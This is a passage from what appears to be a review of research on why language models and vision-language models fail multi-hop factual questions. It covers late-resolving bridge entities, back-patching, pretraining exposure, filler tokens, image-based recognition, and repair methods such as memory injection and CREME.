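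To test the effect of disturbance alone, Lepori and colleagues added random noise to the state at "bank". For each pair of questions, they tried 20 noisy versions at every second layer in the lower half of the model and counted a success if any version worked. Accuracy rose only slightly, much less than with back-patching. Since both methods had many attempts, repeated trying can't fully explain back-patching's gains.

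The noise was weak, though, with a standard deviation of 1% or 5% of the state's values. A state copied from many layers later may differ from the original far more than that. This difference matters for yes/no questions. Lepori and colleagues required the model to answer two opposite questions correctly, which random answers would do a quarter of the time. If large changes made the answers random, a search over dozens of layer pairs would nearly always find a success, while adding weak noise would produce few.

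A "frozen" version of back-patching tests whether the extra computation matters. It inserts the late state at the target layer and again at every layer up to the source, so later words can use the finished state early but the repeated layers can't process it further. This worked about as well as ordinary back-patching, which suggests that back-patching helped on these questions by making the state available earlier rather than by processing it more.

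The same control would be useful for two-hop questions at t1. If a frozen Lennon state at "Imagine" recovered the answer, the benefit would come from letting "is" attend to the Lennon state at an earlier layer. At t2, the frozen version can't change the first token of the answer. No earlier position attends to "is", and its state at the source layer is the same as in the original run, so the rest of the computation is identical. Any recovery of that first token at t2 must therefore come from what the repeated layers do to the copied state.

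To tell the three explanations apart at t2, a researcher would first choose a pair of layers using one set of failed questions and then test it, unchanged, on another. Running "The spouse of John Lennon is" with different layers disabled would help to find which layers the model needs to recall the second fact. The researcher could then compare three patches that change the target state by about the same amount:

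| Patch | If it needs facts in lower layers | If extra computation is enough | If disturbance is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own late state, sent back through layers that hold the second fact | Recovers answers | Recovers answers | Recovers answers |
| The question's own late state, sent back through equally many higher layers that don't hold the fact | Recovers few | Recovers answers | Recovers answers |
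| A late state from another question, sent back through the layers that hold the fact | Recovers few | Recovers few | Recovers answers |

Serval's control corresponds to the last row, but it isn't matched for size. The middle row matters most for depth-local storage, because the first and last rows alone don't separate the effect of access to facts from that of extra computation.

A stricter test is to insert a state from another question at t1. If the researcher inserts a late state from "The spouse of the performer of Halo is", where the bridge entity is Beyoncé, the model should start to answer the question about "Imagine" with "Jay-Z". A disturbance alone would not specifically favour Jay-Z. Shi's insertions of other bridge entities passed a similar test, but those states came from names in neutral sentences, not from the late layers of another two-hop question.

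Even if back-patching passed all of these tests, a successful repair wouldn't establish that the first hop had been late. Extra passes could also help a bridge entity that formed on time but too weakly, and *Layer-Order Inversion* interprets back-patching as compensation for weak recall in the early layers. If lateness were the main cause, t1 patches should recover a larger share of failures in the models where failed questions show the longest delay. The four LLaMA models don't follow that pattern. Patches at t1 recover 39% of the failures in LLaMA 3 8B, which has the longest delay, and 41% in LLaMA 2 7B, which has almost none. A better test would compare individual questions within one model to see whether back-patching recovers the ones where the bridge appeared late.

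## What else could explain the failures?

A model that knows both facts can fail for reasons other than a late first hop. Researchers have proposed several, and some could be true alongside the late-resolution diagnosis.

### Weak recall

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues doubt that models always work through the hops in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions of up to four hops, and recorded the first layer where they could decode each entity. If a model works hop by hop, the first bridge entity should appear at the end of the source entity's name in an earlier layer than the answer appears at the end of the prompt. They call it layer-order inversion when the answer appears in the earlier layer. The table shows their results for questions that Llama 3 answered correctly. The last column covers only questions where they could decode both entities.

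| Hops | First bridge (mean layer) | Answer (mean layer) | Questions where the answer appears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% of 116 |

Only the four-hop average is inverted. GPT-J's averages keep the expected order at every length, with the bridge at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5 in four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues say they observe no inversion in two-hop questions. That is true of the averages, but more than a third of the individual two-hop cases are inverted. Their result therefore limits how far a hop-by-hop account extends to longer chains, but it does not refute the late-resolution diagnosis for two hops.

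Some of the inversions may be noise. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes output from early layers can be close to random, and that a common name such as a country may match the answer by chance. When they kept only the outputs most similar to the question, the four-hop gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one filter and 0.2 with another. Shortcuts may also contribute, since Llama 3 may directly associate the source with the answer in some of the 275 four-hop questions it answered correctly.

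Liu and colleagues explain the inversions with an account they call probabilistic recall-and-extract. Early MLPs bring up many facts related to the text so far, some more strongly than others, and attention in later layers picks out the relevant one. Because recall happens at every position, the final "is" in the Imagine question could bring up Yoko Ono from the general context before the model has identified Lennon. The probability of an answer is then a sum over possible routes:

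P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

A model can answer a multi-hop question by working through each hop or by taking a shortcut and recalling the answer directly. The first route works only if every hop succeeds. If each hop independently succeeded 80% of the time, two hops would succeed 64% of the time and four hops 41%. Direct recall takes only one step, so it should matter more in longer chains.

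To test whether early recall affects the answer, Liu and colleagues ran each question with a corrupted source entity and copied single activations from that run into a normal one. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the last few positions did more harm than corrupting them at the source entity, especially in longer chains. In Llama 3, it did much less harm. Early recall at the end of the prompt therefore seems to matter less in Llama 3, the model whose four-hop average is inverted.

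A model may recall a fact strongly in a one-hop prompt but weakly in a longer question. On failed questions, the later entities could be decoded less often, and the answer often didn't stand out from the bridge entities even in the upper layers. On this view, back-patching works because a late state carries more information about the later entities, and inserting it early makes up for the weak recall there. This would explain why the best t1 patches in LLaMA 2 13B came from low layers and moved the state only a short way.

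Weak recall is hard to tell apart from late recall, since a weakly encoded bridge entity also tends to be detected late. One test would be to strengthen the entity's representation without changing the layer where it appears. That should repair the answer if the representation is too weak, but not if it appears only after the layers that store the second fact.

### Too little exposure in pretraining

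A model may also fail because its training text never combined the facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this with English biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had one friend, one enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. A typical two-hop question asks when someone's friend was born.

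Karmim and colleagues divided the people into two groups. The pretraining text could include two-hop statements about the exposed group, but only single facts about the held-out group. Each person's friends and enemies came from that person's own group, so a held-out person never appeared in a two-hop statement, even as the bridge. The researchers pretrained GPT-2-style models from scratch, fine-tuned them on questions about 75% of the exposed group, and tested them on the other 25% and on the held-out group.

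Fine-tuning did little for two-hop accuracy when pretraining included no two-hop statements. A model fine-tuned on one-hop questions correctly answered 97% of the one-hop questions about the held-out group, but only 1% of the two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions to fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8% for the group those questions were about, but left it at 1% for the held-out group. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters did equally badly.

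Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding to the pretraining text. Some additions were English sentences and others were structured triples, and the two-hop statements could either name the bridge or leave it out. These are four of the results:

| Two-hop statements in pretraining | Exposed group, two hops | Held-out group, two hops | Held-out group, one hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
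| English, bridge left out | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Triples, bridge left out | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| English and triples, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% | 82% |

The additions lowered the model's recall of single facts about the held-out group to 82%, but this can't explain its 1% score on two-hop questions about that group. With 82% recall, a model that combined facts reliably would answer about two-thirds of them (0.82² ≈ 67%). The result is cleaner in a Llama-style model pretrained on triples with the bridge left out. It still answered 99% of one-hop questions about the held-out group, but only 1% of the two-hop questions, compared with 77% of two-hop questions about the exposed group.

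The high scores for the exposed group may not reflect two-hop reasoning. The test questions did not appear in the fine-tuning data, but pretraining had included two-hop statements about the same people, so the model could have memorised some answers. No model scored above 2% on three-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

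A late first hop doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups, because their questions have the same form and pass through the same layers. Depth-local storage explains it better, since training never used the held-out group's facts as second hops. But this design can't show which hop fails, because neither fact in a held-out question appeared in two-hop questions during training. In the symbolic experiments of Ye and colleagues, only the second fact needed that exposure.

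Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether long documents that mention related facts together could provide the same exposure as explicit two-hop statements. Lack of exposure to particular facts can't explain the failures in *Physics of Language Models*, where the prompt supplied all the facts. Those models may have needed more general practice, since the ability began to appear only in the largest training runs. The paper predicts that three hops would require even larger runs.

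### Facts the model can state but not use

Shi attributes failures on facts learned by fine-tuning to how the model stores them. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model can answer "Japan" when asked for her country, but when asked for the head of state of her country, it may name the head of state of her old one. Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the word "Japan" in the layers near the output, while the second hop needs a representation of Japan in the middle layers.

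Shi compared the hidden state at the bridge position with the model's own representations of the old and new entities. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5 7B, the state was closer to the new entity in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards. Replacing that state with the model's own representation of the new entity raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on how the model had learned the fact. Accuracy was at most 20% when the inserted representation was of the old entity or an unrelated one.

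The second hop therefore often works once it receives a suitable bridge. Like the late-resolution diagnosis, this explanation holds that the bridge must be available early enough, but it attributes the failure to how the model learned the first fact. It applies best to edited facts, where an old answer competes with a new one. It doesn't explain why the unedited models combined only about half of the pairs of facts they had learned in pretraining.

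### No intermediate step

A model might not compute the bridge entity at all. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate answers inside Llama 3 3B while it solved their two-hop tasks. Each prompt contained ten worked examples followed by a bare input, such as a film title. The model had to infer that it should give the director's birth year. They left the relations unstated to avoid encouraging the model to work hop by hop.

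Researchers used the logit lens to rank possible outputs at each layer and scored the intermediate answer as 1 divided by its rank. When the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish word. When it had to find the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared clearly, even though the model gave the right year. Most examples clearly fit one of these two patterns, with the intermediate answer's highest score across layers either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of cases.

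How the model represents a task seems to influence which method it uses. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector they could add to the input's embedding to get roughly the output vector for the answer. The better this worked, the less often an intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65). Results were similar in four other models. If one such step takes the model from a film's title to its director's birth year, identifying the director is less necessary.

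These results describe how models succeed, so applying them to failures requires a further inference. If a model relies on a direct association between "Imagine" and a spouse but has learned it poorly, it will fail no matter how early it could have identified Lennon. We would then expect failures to lack a bridge entity at every layer. But across tasks, the presence of an intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). In Biran and colleagues' data, too, the bridge was undetectable at t1 about as often in successes (25–54%) as in failures (22–59%).

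Khandelwal and Pavlick found weaker intermediate answers in failures than in successes when they pooled all the tasks. Within individual tasks, however, many failures contained a clear intermediate answer. They attribute the pooled difference mainly to the mix of tasks, which could also distort Biran and colleagues' comparison of layers.

An intermediate answer may also exist in a form the logit lens can't detect. A version of Patchscopes gave broadly similar results, though the relationship with the embeddings was weaker (r² = 0.30). Direct computation probably accounts for some correct answers, and perhaps for failures with no detectable intermediate answer. It can't explain failures in which the model identifies the intermediate answer but misuses it, for example by giving it as the final answer.

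### A limit other than depth

Filler tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, give a model more positions to work with before it answers, but no more layers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it on standard question-answering and maths tests. More recent models often benefit.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on competition maths problems that they had to answer immediately. Filler that counted to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and so did giving it the problem five times. In weaker models, repetition worked more reliably than filler. For example, repetition raised Qwen3 235B's accuracy from 32% to 36%, while filler had no clear effect.

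The gain doesn't seem to come from the wording of the instructions. When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that filler would follow but left it out, accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as the 45.2% without filler. When he included the filler but didn't explain it, accuracy was 50.4%.

Filler also helps with factual questions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In its two-hop task, a model might have to give the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. The table combines some of the paper's results with those for the two- and three-hop number questions on which Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%.

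| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop number questions | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% |
| Two-hop number questions | Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% |
| Three-hop number questions | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 34% |
| Letter in an unnamed word | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter in an unnamed word | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Sum of two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Chain of equations in the prompt | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |

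Filler adds no depth, because information still can't move back to an earlier layer. If a model identifies Lennon at layer 20 in the position for "Imagine", that result is available to a dot after the question at layer 21 at the earliest, which is no sooner than it is available to the final "is". A hundred dots only add a hundred more positions for computation at each layer. Repeating the question doesn't remove this limit, because at layer 5 the second copy has access to the first copy's layer-4 states but not its finished result.

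Theoretical work makes the same distinction. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial number of padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by shallow circuits whose gates can take majority votes. Repeating the layers more times as the input grows allows deeper computation. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise describes filler tokens as widening computation and a chain of thought as deepening it.

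If filler turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model had enough layers to answer the question. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate on two-hop questions fell from 54% to 40%, so at least a quarter of the failures had some cause other than a simple shortage of layers. The first hop could still have been late in those cases, because a filler position might identify the bridge at an earlier layer than the original position did. Filler could also help by strengthening a weak result, or by giving the model separate places to store different facts.

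Brauer and colleagues found evidence that DeepSeek V3 stored the two facts separately in the two-fact sums. It encoded one fact in the first few filler positions and the other in later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In wrong answers, the sum was missing, though both facts were still decodable. The model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them, even though neither lookup depended on the other.

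Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what it encodes at the filler positions, by replacing it with what the model had encoded for another question. In a task that adds one recalled fact to a given number, this raised the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates and made it the model's actual answer 13% of the time. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with filler as without, but spread over more positions, as one would expect if filler adds width and not depth.

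Adding steps still lowers accuracy when a model has extra positions. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two recalled facts 89% of the time, but only 36% of the time when it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. These models answer four-hop questions from memory at or near chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than 75% of them correctly when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question. Its layers can therefore support four steps in a row when the facts are in the prompt. Recalling facts may take more layers per step, or depend on particular layers.

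### What each account predicts

The table lists the results we would expect under each explanation. These predictions are inferred from what would be missing in each case, and the researchers haven't stated all of them. No single column is enough to show which explanation is right. In the small models of Zhang and colleagues, for example, extra training and shared layers both helped, so either repair could work whether the problem is timing or exposure. Back-patching results help distinguish the explanations only if the layers were chosen in advance and the experiment included a control like Serval's.

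| Account | Bridge entity in failures | Back-patching | More training data | More depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late first hop | Appears at higher layers than in successes | Helps most where the bridge was latest | Helps if the first hop finishes sooner or later layers learn the second fact | Helps if the added layers can look up the second fact |
| Weak recall | Faint at any layer, so it may only look late | Helps by strengthening the bridge, even over a short distance | Helps if it strengthens recall in longer questions | Helps if the added layers strengthen recall |
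| Too little exposure | Can appear on time | Helps if lower layers hold the second fact in a usable form | Helps if it uses the missing facts in combinations | Helps if it repeats layers that hold the facts, but new layers still need training |
| Unusable form | Can be stated as an answer, but the middle layers don't represent it properly | Helps only if a later state has the right form | Repeating the fact does little, but training its representation helps | Does little unless the added layers change the form |
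| No intermediate step | Absent at every layer | At t1, has no bridge to move | Helps if it teaches the direct association or encourages use of the bridge | Does little unless the model starts using the bridge |
| Too little parallel capacity | Can appear on time, but the model fails to combine it with the rest | Does little, because it adds no positions | Helps if the model learns to use its positions better | Does less than filler or repetition |

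## Does the same delay occur when the first hop is recognising an image?

The question "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" takes one lookup. If a model gets a photograph of Williams and the question "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?", it has to recognise him before it can recall the fact. The photograph takes the place of the source entity, Williams is the bridge entity, and Marsha Garces is the answer. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, treat such questions as two-hop problems and suggest that models use too many layers for recognition.

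Pictures are useful for testing the late-resolution diagnosis because researchers can make the first hop harder without changing the second. They can also ask the model to name the person in the picture first, and leave out the cases where it can't.

### How a picture enters a language model

Most vision-language models join an ordinary language model to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns each small patch of the picture into a vector. A connector, often a small MLP, converts these vectors into the format of the language model's input. The resulting image tokens enter the first layer along with the question, and later positions can attend to them as they would to words. LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model built on LLaMA 2, receives 576 image tokens per picture. Joining the two networks takes little training. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the connector,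 and their models still wrote reasonable captions.

A written name reaches the early layers in a familiar form, and Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs then add facts about the person at the name's last token. In a picture, the evidence that the man is Williams is spread over many patches, none of which stands for his name. If the model identifies him only in the middle layers, the early MLPs that would have added facts about him have already run.

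### How much recall a picture costs

Cohen and colleagues built PopVQA, a dataset of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, and tested each model only on entities it could name from the picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 45% of questions correctly when the text named the entity and 28% when it had to use the picture. Accuracy dropped from 66% to 53% for the larger LLaVA-1.6 34B, and from 48% to 43% for Qwen2-VL. When asked for someone's spouse or parent, the models often named the person in the picture. The text-only models that Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou studied made the same mistake, answering with the bridge entity.

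Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared 14 vision-language models on 1,000 questions each, again leaving out pictures that the model misidentified. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. These are nine of the results:

| Model | Entity named in text | Entity shown in picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44% | 28% |
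| Pixtral 12B | 41% | 36% |
| Pixtral Large 124B | 68% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% |

For the LLaVA, Pixtral and Qwen models, the text score comes from the original language model, before its developers trained it on images. Some of the loss could therefore come from forgetting during that training. Cohen and colleagues asked the same model both versions of each question, so forgetting can't explain the 17-point drop they found in LLaVA-1.5 7B.

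Size doesn't prevent the loss, since Pixtral Large has 124 billion parameters and still drops 12 points. Training on images seems to matter more. Gemma 3 was trained on images from the start, and Qwen2.5-VL had further training on more than 4 trillion tokens of mixed data.

### Where the entity appears

To find out when each model identifies the entity, Venhoff and colleagues trained a linear classifier at every layer to tell which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. Each classifier's input was the average of the hidden states at the question's tokens. In the three LLaVA models they tested, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it was high at every layer. The entity thus appears late in the models that lose the most recall, as the diagnosis predicts, but this is a comparison of only five models, which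 differ in many other ways.

A second experiment traced which layers influence the answer. When the text names the entity, all the underlying language models rely on early layers at the name and on middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. Gemma and Qwen also use both groups of layers for pictures, but the LLaVA models use only the later group.

Venhoff and colleagues then tried to supply what was missing from the early layers. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that it got wrong but its original language model got right. They recorded the outputs of the language model's MLPs as it read the entity's name, and inserted them into the LLaVA model's early layers. This recovered 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. The 35% is somewhat inflated, because they chose the position by estimating where the insertion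 would most favour the language model's answer, which they already knew to be right. The inserted outputs may also contain the required fact itself. The experiment shows that early recall is missing, but not that late recognition is the reason.

Cohen and colleagues tested that link more directly. They froze the image states at an early layer, so every layer up to 20 received the same states, and checked whether the model could still name the entity. For two versions of LLaVA-MORE, they separated the entities the model could still name when the states were frozen before layer 5 from those that needed more processing. If late recognition causes the loss, the first group should lose less when a picture replaces the name. It lost slightly more, with drops of 18.2 points against 15.4 in one version and 18.3 against 17.0 in the other.

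This result is less damaging to the diagnosis than it looks. The models were also more accurate on the early group when given the name, so their accuracy had further to fall. As a share of that accuracy, the early group lost slightly less (41% against 44%, and 44% against 50%). Freezing also shows only that the image states needed no further processing. The models may still not have identified the person at the question's positions until the middle layers. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the identity doesn't reach those positions soon enough, much as *CaKE* found for bridge entities in text.

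### Copying image states back

If image states become useful too late, back-patching them should help. Venhoff and colleagues tried this on the same failed questions and recovered only 13% of them. Unlike Biran and colleagues, they used one fixed choice of layers per model, which makes the figure easier to interpret. But the layers they chose don't test the diagnosis well. In the two smaller models, they copied layers 6–16 into layers 1–11, so most of the copied states came from layers before the entity becomes readable. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they copied layers 27–37 into layers 13–23, which are too high for the copied states to reach the early MLPs.

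*Same Task, Different Circuits* searched for the best layers to back-patch on five tasks. Each question came in two versions, one with a picture and one with matching text. The researchers copied all the image states from later layers into earlier ones, in blocks of one, three or five layers, and kept the best setting for each model and task. Most of the settings they tried copied from the upper half of the model into the lower half, although a few of the best settings lie outside that range. The researchers apparently chose each setting using the same questions they used to measure the gains, which would inflate the results.

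The table covers four of the tasks. Each cell gives accuracy with pictures, the gain from back-patching in percentage points, and accuracy with matching text.

| Task | Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 70.9%, +4.2, 79.3% | 66.1%, +1.3, 49.3% | 73.4%, +2.9, 89.3% |
| Order of coloured objects | 74.2%, +0.6, 86.8% | 80.6%, +4.0, 77.4% | 46.0%, +1.5, 76.1% |
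| Factual recall | 68.1%, +0.3, 73.5% | 45.0%, +2.4, 83.4% | 66.5%, +1.8, 80.7% |
| Mood of a scene | 92.6%, +2.1, 97.4% | 69.7%, +17.8, 98.3% | 92.6%, +5.5, 98.7% |

Back-patching closed an average of about 32% of the gap between pictures and text across all five tasks. That average is a poor guide to two-hop questions, because only the factual recall task requires the model to identify an entity and retrieve a fact about it. On that task, back-patching closed about 6% of the gap in Qwen2-VL and Pixtral, and 13% in Gemma. If the test used all 1,265 questions in the dataset, the gain in Qwen2-VL is about four more correct answers, which the best of several hundred settings could easily achieve by luck. The method did better on VQAv2, a standard set of general questions about pictures, where accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

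The researchers applied the same patches to the matching text to separate the effect of extra computation from that of making later states available sooner. Text states are already in a form the language model can use, so any gain from patching them should come from extra computation. Pictures gained more than text in roughly 79% of cases. Factual recall was again an exception, with text gaining more than pictures at over half of the layer pairs in Qwen2-VL and Gemma.

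The control also favours pictures on some tasks because text scores have little room to improve. Gemma judged the mood of a scene correctly from text 98.7% of the time, so no patch could have added the 5.5 points that pictures gained. The control also doesn't rule out that extra computation helps pictures more than text, for instance because image states start out less complete. A frozen patch like the one Lepori and colleagues used would test this. Repeating the patch up to ten times lowered accuracy in almost every case, which counts against the idea that more passes always help.

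### Are image states usable from the start?

Some researchers find that image tokens are meaningful as soon as they enter the language model. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) tested two PaliGemma models and Qwen2-VL 2B. Image states changed little between layers, while text states changed a lot. When they replaced the image states in the last three layers of PaliGemma 3B with those from layers 2–4, the model's output hardly changed (a divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 for the same swap with text). In the 10-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2, a similar swap even raised the score of the correct answer. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image states are usable early, but that the model does not use them until late layers.

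The swap is weak evidence for early usability, because image states may no longer matter in the last layers. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, blurred pictures, darkened them or added noise until models answered wrongly, then restored the clean image states at one layer at a time. Restoring them early brought back nearly all the correct answers, but the effect fell by half around layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 7B, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL 7B and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4 12B. Near the end it was almost zero, so any replacement there would leave the answer much the same, whether or not the early states were usable. The PaliGemma models were not among the seven in this study, and the higher score in PaliGemma 2 suggests that late image states still have some effect in that model.

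Krojer and colleagues provide better evidence that image tokens carry meaning early. They compared each image token's hidden state with a large store of hidden states recorded while the language model read captions, then used a judge model to check whether the nearest matches described that part of the picture. Across 15 models and all the layers they examined, 68% of image tokens had a fitting description. The logit lens gave a fitting description for only 24%, so it underestimates how early image states become meaningful.

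At the input, the image states usually matched text states from around layers 8–16 most closely. That could explain why an image can be meaningful from the start but still fail to trigger recall. The first layers receive vectors in a form that text takes on only later, and the MLPs that look up facts about names may not respond to that form. But Krojer and colleagues didn't test how the image states affect answers, and a match such as "tower" doesn't identify which tower it is.

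The disagreement comes mainly from differences in method. *Same Task, Different Circuits* compared image states with text states at the same layer and found that they become more alike with depth. Krojer and colleagues allowed matches from any layer. If image states barely change, the similarity may grow because the text states change to resemble them. Venhoff and colleagues instead measured when the entity becomes readable at the question's positions.

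The task matters too. Shanbhag and colleagues only asked how many objects a picture contained, using 100–200 samples, and a model can count objects without knowing what they are called. Bhutani and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 7B made little use of the image states after layer 10 on general multiple-choice questions. When Cohen and colleagues asked the same model to name an entity, swapping in the image states of a different entity still changed the answer until about layer 20. Differences between models also matter, as the contrast between LLaVA and Gemma 3 shows, but they can't be the whole explanation because members of the Qwen2-VL family appear on both sides.

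### Recognition in newer models

Some newer models still have trouble recalling facts about entities shown in pictures rather than named, but other failures are more common. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. In 14–21% of PopVQA questions, the model recognised the entity but answered correctly only when the question named it. In about 37%, it recognised the entity but answered wrongly even when given the name, and in 9–23% it didn't recognise the entity.

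Gemma 3 12B lost nothing overall in the comparison by Venhoff and colleagues. That can be consistent with the 14–21%, because gains on questions that the picture made easier can offset losses on those it made harder. Vo and colleagues also used an easier recognition test, in which the model had to confirm the right name and reject three wrong ones. A model may pass that test without being able to produce the name itself.

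Writing out the name lets the model start the second hop from its first layer, as it does in text. In Venhoff and colleagues' test, using a chain of thought raised Pixtral 12B's score from 36% to 48% and Pixtral Large's from 56% to 71%, which closed the gap with their language models, but lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's score by one percentage point.

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined four recent models that reason at length before answering, including Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 12B. On average, 76.3% of the models' errors came from mistaking the pictured entity for another. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. In these cases, the models had stored the right fact but retrieved one about the wrong person or place.

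Min and colleagues also took questions the model sometimes got right, selected reasoning that had ended in the wrong entity, and inserted a distinguishing detail just before the first wrong guess. In a painting of two bearded men, for example, the keys beside one of them identify Saint Peter. Such details raised recognition by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. These models usually fail the first hop because they settle on the wrong entity, and giving the second hop more layers would not correct that.

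## What other repairs exist, and what must each be told in advance?

Back-patching needs the right answer, because nothing else shows which pair of layers worked. Other repairs need less. Memory injection and CREME need the name of the bridge entity, CaKE needs a fact the model should learn, and back attention needs a set of training questions. The repairs that need the least repeat some of the model's layers for every input. They would be the easiest to use, but the main studies of them tested maths, science and common sense, not two-hop recall.

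### Supplying the bridge entity

If a model fails "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" because it hasn't identified John Lennon, a researcher can insert Lennon into the computation. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, did this with two GPT-2 models. A model's output step has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores possible next tokens by comparing the final hidden state with these vectors. Memory injection takes the vectors for the tokens of "John Lennon" and adds them to the attention update at one layer:

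new attention update = old attention update + τ × (sum of the name's token vectors)

The method needs no training, but someone has to choose the name, the layer and the strength, τ. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried every layer with strengths from 1 to 15 and kept the best combination for each model and set of prompts.

| Model (layers) | Prompts | Right answer's probability before | Best layer and strength | Average increase |
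|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12) | 106 written by hand | 8.7% | 7, 3 | 45% |
| GPT-2 Large (36) | 106 written by hand | 15.7% | 14, 10 | 68% |
| GPT-2 Small (12) | 1,000 from templates | 0.09% | 6, 5 | 424% |
| GPT-2 Large (36) | 1,000 from templates | 0.2% | 8, 9 | 204% |

The increases are relative, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. The template prompts are ordinary two-hop questions, such as the country of citizenship of a film's director, but the large gains on them mean little because a fivefold increase from 0.09% still leaves the right answer below half a percent. Even when the prompt named the bridge entity, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer a probability of only 0.07%, so it mostly lacked the second fact.

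The handwritten prompts are better evidence because GPT-2 had learned more of the facts. For example, injecting "Mount Everest" into a prompt about the location of the world's highest peak raised the probability of "Himalayan" from 3.4% to 22.6%. The content of the injection mattered, since common words chosen without regard to the question lowered the right answer's probability by 4–10% on average on these prompts. In GPT-2 Large, however, such words raised the right answer's probability by 4–18% on the template prompts, which suggests that disturbance alone produced a small part of the gain on those prompts.

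Memory injection is more useful as an experiment than as a repair, because anyone who can supply Lennon's name could also write it in the prompt and ask a one-hop question.

*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a repair called CREME. It also needs to be told the bridge entity, but it changes the model permanently, so one edit can help with later questions. Li and colleagues first sorted the errors of LLaMA 2 7B on 200 two-hop questions. The most common error, at 36%, was to give the bridge entity as the answer. In 15% the bridge seemed to get lost, in 12% the model took a misleading shortcut from the source, and in 14% it gave a nearby wrong answer, such as Los Angeles for the capital of the United States.

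Only the Los Angeles type looked like late resolution. In Li and colleagues' example of it, the logit lens found the bridge at the last layer, while in their examples of the other types, the bridge was faint or missing. These are single examples, and the logit lens tends to find entities later than Patchscopes does, but they agree with the other evidence that lateness explains only some failures.

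To find where to edit, Li and colleagues ran the model on a failed two-hop question and on its second hop alone (in the running example, this would be "The spouse of John Lennon is"). They then replaced one attention or MLP output at a time in the two-hop run with the matching output from the one-hop run. Replacing the attention output at the last token around layers 18 and 19 raised the right answer's probability most.

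CREME builds that replacement into the model's parameters. In each edited layer, a matrix W converts the combined output of the attention heads into the attention update. Let k\* be the input to W in the two-hop run and v\* its output in the one-hop run. The edit finds a new matrix Ŵ that solves

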